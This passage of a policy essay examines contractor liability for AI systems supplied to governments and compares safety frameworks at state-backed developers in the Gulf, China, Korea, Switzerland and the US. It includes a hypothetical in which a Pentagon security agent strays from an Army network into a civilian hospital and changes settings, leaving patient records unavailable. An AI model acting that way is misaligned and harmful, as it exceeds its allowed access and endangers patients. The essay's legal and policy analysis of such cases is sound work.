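The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) notes that Congress could pass a law to protect contractors, as it did for atomic weapons testing. That precedent is discouraging for victims. A 1984 law made the government the defendant in place of its testing contractors, and courts then rejected claims because officials had discretion over how to run the tests. Congress set up a compensation programme in 1990.

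#### When the government agrees to pay

A contractor can also ask the government for an indemnity, a promise made in advance to cover its losses. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, allows this for some contracts connected with national defence. The standard clause, FAR's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), covers only risks that the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". The contractor's insurance pays first, the contractor bears the deductible, and the head of the agency must find each payment just and reasonable.

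The clause is generous even to contractors that behave badly. If a company's senior managers cause harm through wilful misconduct, the company loses cover for damage to its own property and for most claims by the government. The exclusion doesn't mention claims by injured outsiders, so the government might still have to pay those.

A separate law allows similar indemnities for military research, according to DFARS's *Indemnification under research and development contracts*. When a contract includes both research and other work, DFARS's *Indemnification under contracts involving both research and development and other work* applies Public Law 85-804 only to the work that the research law does not cover. A developer might therefore need one indemnity for training an experimental military model and another for running it. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court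 Ruling* quotes a contractors' lawyer who thinks companies may seek more indemnities after *Hencely*.

For a victim, an indemnity is much better than the *Boyle* defence, because the victim can still win and the government pays, whereas a successful defence leaves the victim with nothing from the supplier. But both reduce the developer's financial incentive to be careful. A government that offered an indemnity could restore some of that incentive by requiring a large insurance deductible and an external audit.

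### Suing a government corporation

A government-owned company can be easier to sue than a government department. In the Supreme Court's *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019), the authority's workers were raising a fallen power line from a river when Gary Thacker drove his boat into it at high speed. The collision seriously injured him and killed his passenger. Lower courts dismissed his negligence claim because the workers had used their discretion.

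The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Congress had provided that the authority could "sue and be sued", so it was as liable for its commercial activities as a private electricity company. It might keep some immunity for governmental activities, such as compulsory purchases of land, but only if a lawsuit would gravely interfere with them. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether a commercial or governmental activity had injured Thacker.

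If a national AI corporation had the same legal terms, a business could probably sue it for selling a faulty model. A cyber operation it carried out for an intelligence agency would look governmental. Training a model for both purposes would be harder to classify, and no court appears to have considered it.

But a new corporation wouldn't automatically have those terms. Congress excluded the Tennessee Valley Authority from the Tort Claims Act, whereas negligence claims against many other federal bodies have to go through the Act, which exempts discretionary decisions. To give victims the rights that Thacker had, Congress would have to exclude the AI corporation from the Act as well as give it the power to "sue and be sued".

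### A damaged hospital network

Suppose a developer supplies the Pentagon with an AI agent that finds and repairs security flaws in military networks. The agent follows a connection from an Army medical system into a civilian hospital and changes settings there, making patient records unavailable for four days. The hospital turns ambulances away, loses $30 million and sues the developer under state law, arguing that the agent should have asked a person before accessing any system outside an approved list.

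If the Pentagon specified the safeguards, the developer has a good chance of winning. Perhaps officials considered human approval and rejected it because attacks move too fast, then specified in detail which controls the agent should have. A developer that built those controls as instructed and disclosed the dangers it knew of would meet all three *Boyle* conditions. The hospital could sue the government, but the discretionary-function exception protects judgments like choosing speed over human approval, so the hospital might recover nothing from either party.

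Whether the agent met the specification could still be in dispute. If the contract required the agent never to leave approved systems, the developer broke the specification and probably loses the defence. If the contract required the agent to stay inside them in 99.9% of runs, the agent might meet the specification and still damage the hospital.

The defence is much weaker if the Pentagon merely accepted the developer's safeguards, for example by buying the agent by its product name, as it might order a standard helicopter. But *Boyle* doesn't require officials to design the feature themselves. If they studied the developer's documents, questioned the lack of a human approval step and then approved the design, a court might treat it as the government's choice. A quick signature or a general performance test is less likely to be enough.

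Even if the government wrote every specification, the developer loses the defence if its own tests had shown the agent leaving approved networks and it didn't tell the Pentagon, which had no other way of knowing. But the defence requires the developer to warn only of dangers it actually knew about. A developer that tests less has less to disclose, so *Boyle* could discourage testing unless a contract or statute requires it.

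In an ordinary commercial sale to a bank, the developer couldn't use *Boyle* as a defense. The hospital could sue the developer over the agent's design and the bank over how it used the agent. A liability limit in the sales contract normally wouldn't bind the hospital, which never agreed to it.

| Situation | Claim against the developer | Claim against the user |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon specified the safeguards | Probably fails if the agent conformed and the developer disclosed known dangers | Probably fails |
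| Pentagon merely accepted the developer's safeguards | Can probably proceed | **Unsettled:** depends on whether officials made a policy choice |
| Developer hid a known danger | Can probably proceed | Probably fails, unless officials broke a binding rule |
| Commercial sale to a bank | Can probably proceed | Can probably proceed |

Even if a claim can proceed, the hospital may lose. It has to prove what caused the failure, and many states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. A patient physically injured by the shutdown would have a simpler case. Courts also disagree about when software counts as a product, which affects whether a victim can use the stricter rules on defective products.

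No court appears to have applied *Boyle* to a frontier AI system. Judges would have to decide whether a required success rate is a "reasonably precise" specification, whether a general warning that AI can behave unpredictably is enough, and whether the government's approval of one version covers a later update. Lower courts have disagreed about whether the defence extends beyond military equipment, so a developer that supplied the same system to a civilian agency would be less certain of protection.

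### When a developer's conduct counts as the state's own

If the hospital were in another country, that country's government might hold the United States responsible under international law. The usual starting point is a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat many of the articles as binding custom, although they are not a treaty.

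Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, such as its ministries and armed forces, counts as the state's own. Article 5 adds other bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they are using that authority. A company that runs a prison is a common example. Article 8 covers people or groups who carry out the conduct at issue on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control.

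A public AI agency would normally fall under Article 4, but state ownership alone doesn't make a company part of the state. The Commission's commentary explains that international law generally respects companies as separate legal persons. If Humain sold a faulty model to a foreign hospital, this would normally be the company's conduct, not Saudi Arabia's. It would become Saudi Arabia's conduct if Saudi officials used their control to make Humain put a hidden flaw in the model.

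The International Court of Justice set a demanding standard for state control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels, but the court did not attribute all their abuses to it. For that, the United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the abuses happened. By that standard, funding an AI developer and choosing its directors would not make every harmful act by the developer an act of the state.

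Private ownership of a system doesn't protect the state from responsibility either. If the US Army runs a private company's agent and the agent damages a foreign hospital, the operation is the Army's conduct, which Article 4 attributes to the United States. The United States probably couldn't escape responsibility by saying that the agent had exceeded its instructions, since a state is responsible even when its officials exceed theirs. But no international court appears to have decided such a case involving AI.

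The injured country must also show that the conduct broke an international obligation. Governments disagree about when a cyber operation violates another country's sovereignty, especially if it causes no physical damage. Even if the developer's conduct isn't attributable to a state, the state can sometimes be responsible for its own failure to prevent harm, for example if it knew a company on its territory was attacking foreign networks and did nothing.

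#### What a foreign victim can recover

A foreign hospital would have little chance of suing the US government in an American court, because the Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise abroad. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, even if the mistake happened in the United States. The hospital could still sue the developer. Koesters and Lemons see a growing risk for suppliers from a 2026 appeals court decision, *Al Shimari v. CACI*. The decision allowed foreign victims to hold a defence contractor liable for conspiring with its military customer.

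International law mainly gives the claim to the hospital's government. It can demand that the United States stop the conduct, repair the damage and pay compensation, though the hospital may first have to try any effective remedies in American courts. The government can also settle the claim cheaply or choose not to pursue it. The International Court of Justice can hear the dispute only if both countries have consented, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s.

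In 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Victims' relatives sued the government and the makers of the ship's computerised Aegis air-defence system, which they said was defective. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed both claims because the deaths arose from combat. After *Hencely*, a court might look more closely at the claim against the manufacturers and ask whether the Navy had approved the feature at fault.

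Iran also took the United States to the International Court of Justice, relying on treaties that both countries had joined. They settled in 1996, before the court ruled. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families but did not accept legal liability.

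## Safety practice at state-backed developers

An AI developer can do most of its safety work long before an accident leads to a lawsuit, by testing a model before release, publishing its conditions for release and letting outsiders check its work. State-backed developers vary widely in how much of this they do, and so do private ones, which makes the effect of ownership hard to isolate.

### Who kept the Seoul promise

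In May 2024, sixteen companies and institutes signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. The commitments were voluntary, and there was no penalty for breaking them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists among the signatories G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), both from Abu Dhabi, and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai, whose investors include several city governments. Mistral, which is part-owned by France's public investment bank, also signed.

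Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve of them had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). G42 was the only one of the four state-backed signatories to have done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other three, TII, Zhipu and Mistral, among the companies that had not.

Only one of the four state-backed signatories delivered, compared with eleven of the other sixteen, but nationality explains most of the gap. Nine of the eleven American signatories delivered, and none of the eleven is state-backed. Outside the United States, one of the four state-backed signatories delivered, compared with two of the five others, Naver of South Korea and Cohere of Canada. Cohere might itself count as state-backed, because the Canadian government has promised it up to C$240 million for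 computing. If it does, the state-backed signatories did better than the others outside the United States, with two of five delivering compared with one of four.

An update to the International AI Safety Report found that companies' implementation of their published frameworks was mixed and that outsiders could not easily verify it, according to *Second key update*, a summary by Australia's Department of Industry.

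### Three developers in Abu Dhabi

Abu Dhabi, the largest of the United Arab Emirates, backs three developers that behave quite differently, although they share a government.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, chairs the board of G42, a commercial group, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. In 2024 he was also the UAE's national security adviser (Fortune, 2024). G42 began in 2018 under the sheikh's Royal Group, and the state investor Mubadala bought a stake in 2020, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. The American firm Silver Lake invested $800 million a year later. Microsoft (2024) announced a $1.5 billion investment in return for a minority stake and a board seat. G42 rarely discloses the size of its shareholders' stakes, so outsiders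 cannot tell exactly how much of it the state owns.

G42 has the most developed safety documentation of any Gulf developer. It wrote its framework with METR and the French nonprofit SaferAI, and presented it in Paris on time. According to its summary of the framework, G42 sets thresholds for help with biological weapons and for automated cyberattacks, and may later add thresholds for autonomous operation and manipulation. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards against misuse and theft, each graded on its own four-level scale. G42 may release a model's weights openly at the lowest level of the theft scale, but at the third level it must encrypt them and require several people to authorise access.

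G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes an internal review committee that assesses systems before development and again before deployment, and can halt a project "in extreme cases". Staff and partners can report concerns through an anonymous hotline run by another company. G42 also promised yearly external audits of its governance.

The report gives no audit results or incident count. Its clearest figure is that 92% of full-time staff had completed basic AI training. G42 described its top oversight council as "ready to actively engage", which suggests that the council had not yet done much. The council takes its authority from the chief executive and reports to the board that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, so nobody in this structure could easily refuse a request from the country's security leadership. None of the published thresholds covers state surveillance, an awkward omission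 for a company that, as Fortune noted, has faced spying allegations over its ties to an app that others identified as spyware.

The Abu Dhabi government wholly owns TII, the applied research arm of its Advanced Technology Research Council. TII is best known for its Falcon models. In 2023 it released Falcon 180B, which had 180 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was then among the largest models anyone could download. Its recent releases are much smaller. Bernama's *TII Launches Falcon Reasoning* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters, and in May TII (2026) announced a vision model with 600 million.

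TII's chief executive told Computer Weekly that Abu Dhabi's research is "safe, transparent and sovereign by design". The institute does work on AI safety and evaluation, but by December 2025 it had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. A developer of small models has less need for a framework covering catastrophic risks. Still, TII signed only eight months after releasing Falcon 180B, and it could have published a short document explaining why its current models fall below any sensible threshold.

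The third developer is the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) at the state-founded Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). On 3 September 2026 it released K2 Horizon, a set of six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. MBZUAI (2026) calls it the largest fully open release in history and says the weights, code, training data and methods are all available. But *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, IFM's model card for the largest model, says that the institute had released the final weights and that the data and training code "will be released".

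K2 Horizon is probably the strongest model that any of the three has built. In IFM's comparison, it scored 70% on a test of working in a computer terminal, against 81% for the best closed model, and 9% on research-level physics, against 23%. The comparison left out the strongest private models of the time, such as Anthropic's Fable 5.

K2 Horizon is almost certainly below California's legal threshold of 10^26 operations. A common estimate of training computation is six times the parameters in use times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. K2 Horizon uses 23 billion parameters at a time, so it would need about 725 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Developers of open models have typically used 15 to 40 trillion.

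Neither the announcement nor the model card reports a safety test. IFM's *K2 Think V2* does report safety scores for an earlier model. That model averaged 97% to 98% on three groups of tests, covering harmful content, truthfulness and social values, but scored 83% on the fourth, "Data & Infrastructure". IFM rated that result a "Critical" risk and acknowledged that the model could handle personal information better, yet released the weights anyway. The institute deserves credit for publishing a bad result, but a framework would have had to state in advance whether a critical rating stops a release.

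### Humain

Saudi Arabia's Humain is the clearest case of a state-owned developer. The country's Public Investment Fund owns all of it (Ata, *Saudi Arabia launches Humain Chat, its most advanced Arabic AI*). The fund has allocated more than $40 billion to AI ventures including Humain, mostly for data centres, chips and energy (OECD, *HumAIn*, 2026). Humain's first chatbot ran on an ALLaM model with 34 billion parameters.

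GDN Online reports that a newer Humain model, humain-m3, had the highest average score across seven Arabic benchmarks. Humain planned to finish safety training and release the weights about a month later, under the licence of the Chinese developer MiniMax. The name and licence suggest that Humain adapted MiniMax's M3 model rather than training its own from scratch. If so, MiniMax made many of the decisions that matter for safety, such as what data to train on, and the Saudi owner could at best test for the consequences.

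Holding back the weights until safety training is complete is sensible, but Humain has published no framework showing what tests the model must pass. The company was founded a year after the Seoul commitments and has not joined them. The state's share of Humain may also shrink. Fortune's *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (2026) reports that the company was looking for outside money as the kingdom restrained its spending.

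### How China steers its developers

The Chinese state owns few of the country's leading AI developers but has several ways to influence all of them. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering".

China's most direct safety requirement is that a company file a chatbot with the internet regulator, including test results, before offering it to the Chinese public. Under a standard that a government committee published in 2024, the company assembles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and at most 5% of a set it should answer. By March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing process. American developers face no requirement this specific. But the 31 risks, like China's 2023 rules, mostly concern content and personal rights rather than weapons or loss of control.

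State investment gives officials another way to influence developers. In 2025, investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai committed a total of about 2.8 billion yuan (roughly $390 million) to Zhipu. None of them gained control, and the company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. City investors mostly want a promising company to bring jobs and offices to their area, so they have no obvious reason to ask for slower releases. The national government has sometimes bought influence for much less. In 2021, a state-backed company took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which came with one of three board seats.

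Computing and procurement matter more as American export controls make chips scarce. Local governments issue vouchers that pay part of a developer's computing bill, and officials have discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips. According to The Cairo Review, the agency that supervises the largest state-owned companies has pushed them to build computing capacity and work with AI developers. The current five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing services, model evaluation and national monitoring. A developer that depends on the state for chips and customers has good reason to follow officials' informal advice.

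If officials exert this kind of control too heavily, the best engineers may leave and the models may fall behind. Beijing understands this risk, according to the Cairo Review. It could use the same tools to enforce strict rules on catastrophic risk, but so far it has mostly used them for other purposes.

Shanghai AI Laboratory is one of two public research institutes that do some of the safety work the companies neglect. The city government helped to set it up in 2020, and it develops the Intern models, the largest of which has about a trillion parameters. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety consultancy. The framework defines "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings.

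The laboratory then tested models from several countries against these lines in seven areas, including cyberattack, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow lines for biological and chemical risks. The laboratory has published a fuller account of dangerous capabilities than China's large commercial developers have. It is less clear whether the laboratory's own releases must pass the tests.

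The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a nonprofit that the science ministry and the Beijing city government support. Its 2021 model, Wu Dao 2.0, had 1.75 trillion parameters. The academy has since fallen well behind the companies, and its recent Emu3.5, which handles images and video, has 34 billion. It runs a platform that evaluates other developers' models but has published no safety framework for its own. In March 2024 it hosted a meeting at which Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines for AI.

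### Public money in South Korea and the United States

South Korea sponsors private companies to build national models. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to share computing, data and other support from a programme worth about 530 billion won ($390 million). The ministry planned to eliminate teams at regular reviews, scoring them on benchmarks, expert judgment and users' opinions.

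At the first review, in January 2026, the ministry dropped Naver and a games company's AI arm. Naver's model used a component from Alibaba, which broke the requirement for independence from foreign technology. Naver was the only one of the five on METR's list of published frameworks. The ministry enforced its independence requirement but apparently had no comparable rule about safety frameworks. LG AI Research scored highest, with a 236-billion-parameter model. LG did test the model on its own safety benchmark, which includes topics that are sensitive in Korea.

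The US Energy Department's work is harder to classify. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one AI platform for research. The department announced about $320 million in early funding that December, and two dozen organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to take part. The most capable models in the programme therefore come from private companies, and the laboratories' own models, such as Argonne's AuroraGPT family, are much smaller.

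The order requires the department to vet users, protect data and follow federal cybersecurity rules, but it sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities and does not require a safety framework. That may be reasonable for small scientific models, but the laboratories' models may not stay small. Argonne plans a machine called Solstice with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If each chip ran at a third of its rated speed, Solstice could perform 10^26 operations in about 15 days. California's law would probably not apply to a model trained this way, and the department would be checking the safety of its own model.

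### Apertus and full openness

Switzerland's Apertus comes closest to the ideal of an AI model as a public good. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The research initiative behind it started with 20 million Swiss francs and more than 10 million hours of chip time on a public supercomputer. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the same estimate, its training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

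The universities published the model's weights, training code and intermediate versions, along with the means to reconstruct the training data. They excluded from training any data from websites that had asked AI companies not to crawl them, even when the request came after the data was collected. They also changed the training method to make the model less likely to repeat long passages of its training data, and published the documents that EU law requires from model providers.

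An outsider can check things about Apertus that METR could check at Anthropic only with the company's permission. A researcher who suspects that someone planted a hidden loyalty in the model can search the training data and compare earlier versions to see when a behaviour appeared. No classification rule or confidentiality agreement prevents this, and a future Swiss government could not withdraw the copies people already have. This largely answers the fear that a state will use ownership to hide its work.

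Openness makes an audit possible, but few people will spend months examining a model that trails the leaders, and repeating the training to verify it would take millions of chip-hours. The Apertus team ran standard tests for bias, toxicity and harmful answers, but it has not published a framework listing the capabilities that would make it withhold a future version.

The team also gave up most of its control at release. It cannot watch for misuse, withdraw a copy or stop someone from training the safeguards away. If someone asks for their personal data to be deleted, the developers can add it to a filter, but the filter works only for users who download and apply the updated file. These limits matter little for a model like Apertus, but they would make full openness the wrong policy for a model that could help build a biological weapon, even if a public university released it with democratic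 funding.

### The developers side by side

In the table, "none known" means that the developer has made nothing of the kind public. It may still do the work privately.

| Developer | Ownership or funding | Strongest known model | Safety framework | Pre-release tests | External audit | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Abu Dhabi investors; Microsoft's $1.5 billion minority stake | Jais 2, 70 billion parameters | Yes, 2025 | Requires adversarial testing | Promised yearly; no results published | Hotline; no figures |
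| TII | Abu Dhabi government; budget not public | Falcon family, up to 180 billion | None by December 2025 | No dangerous-capability tests known | None known | None known |
| IFM | State-founded university; budget not public | K2 Horizon, 375 billion | None known | Published for K2 Think V2, not on K2 Horizon's card | None known | None known |
| Humain | Wholly owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund | humain-m3 | None known | Safety training planned before release of weights | None known | None known |
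| Shanghai AI Laboratory | City-backed; budget not public | Intern-S1-Pro, about 1 trillion | Yes, 2025 | Tests models from many developers | None known | None known |
| Beijing Academy of AI | City and science ministry; budget not public | Emu3.5, 34 billion | None known | Evaluates others' models | None known | None known |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Listed company; about 2.8 billion yuan from city investors in 2025 | GLM 5.2, 753 billion | None | Filing tests | None known | Some internal procedures |
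| Apertus | 20 million francs and public computing | 70 billion | None; EU documents published | Bias, toxicity and harmful answers | None known, but anyone can inspect it | None known |
| LG AI Research | Private, with support from a 530 billion won state programme | K-EXAONE, 236 billion | No Seoul-style framework known | Own safety benchmark | None known | None known |
| US Energy Department | Federal; about $320 million in early Genesis funding | AuroraGPT; private models through partners | None known | None known for its own models | None known | None known |
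| OpenAI (private) | Investors value it above $850 billion | Among the world's strongest | Yes | Broad, with outside testers | METR investigated one incident | Misuse reports; METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in |
| Google DeepMind (private) | Alphabet, a listed company | Among the world's strongest | Yes, updated April 2026 | Yes, with some outside testers | No independent audit of its framework | Google reports on misuse |

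The two private developers do better in almost every column. They also have far more money than most of the others, and their models would do much more harm if something went wrong. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is in its third major version, and a company without dangerous models would have had little reason to revise one so often.

### Grades from the 2026 safety index

The best-known comparison of safety practice is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, which has campaigned for a pause in frontier AI development, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a company survey, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded each company in each area, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

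| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
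| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The index omits every developer that a government owns outright, so it cannot be used to test the main claim about state ownership. Among the companies with state shareholders, Z.ai ranked fifth overall and Mistral last. xAI, an American company with no US government shareholder, ranked between them. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential and gives no margin of error, so the small gaps near the bottom also mean little.

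Even the highest-graded developers have foreign state investors. Sovereign funds from Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund has invested in OpenAI, and Humain announced a $3 billion investment in xAI in February 2026. Developers with small, passive state holdings evidently include those with the best grades and some with the worst.

The grades do partly reflect Chinese steering. Z.ai and Alibaba scored C- on current harms, such as harmful content, which was better than Meta or xAI, but both failed on risk assessment, which covers dangerous capabilities. This roughly matches the filing rules, which test for current harms but mostly leave out dangerous capabilities. The reviewers also attributed both companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation. They said the companies' habit of deferring to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as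 a strategy for highly advanced AI. Regulation doesn't fully explain the grades, because DeepSeek faces the same rules and got a D- on current harms.

High grades don't guarantee lasting commitments, either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. The reviewers also treated some state ties as dangerous in themselves. They criticised the industry's turn to military work and urged Anthropic to set stronger safeguards for it.

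A state-backed developer that publishes little is not unusual among AI developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers' transparency fell in 2025 after rising the year before, and that they rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks for their frontier models.

### Does any pattern survive?

The evidence is too limited for a statistical test. There are only about ten sizeable state-backed developers, their governments differ in almost every way, and most of their models are less capable than frontier models. A fair comparison would need a state-owned and a private developer with equally capable models in the same country, and no such pair exists. The Seoul pledge results also reversed when one company was moved between categories.

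None of the ten state-backed developers in the table has published a completed external safety audit or a public record of incidents. This weakness counts against the claim that public ownership by itself makes developers accountable. It is weaker evidence that public ownership causes the secrecy, since Mistral and DeepSeek have published no such audit either.

The type of institution seems to matter more than who owns it. Universities and research institutes tend to publish weights, data and test methods because academics earn credit for publishing. Commercial groups are more likely to publish rules and announce committees, which reassure customers and partners. IFM and G42, which are in the same emirate, fit this pattern. TII, a research institute, releases weights but had no framework, which shows how easily such institutes can leave one out.

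Outside pressure may explain G42's safety framework better than its ownership does. Microsoft's investment came with a binding agreement on responsible development, backed by assurances to the American and Emirati governments. G42 signed the Seoul commitments a month later. It also needs American chips, so it has to convince the US government that it can be trusted. TII and IFM have no foreign company on their boards asking for a framework. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since G42 might still have written a framework to win customers.

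G42 may soon provide a better test of how state control affects safety practice. In September 2026, it was in early talks about taking an American company as majority shareholder or setting up a new entity in the United States, according to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026). Nobody had made a final decision. G42's permission to buy advanced chips without individual US licences lasts only until about April 2027, and it would have to change its structure to keep the supply. If the state gives up control, researchers could compare G42's audits, incident reports and refusals before and after the change, provided that it publishes enough of them.
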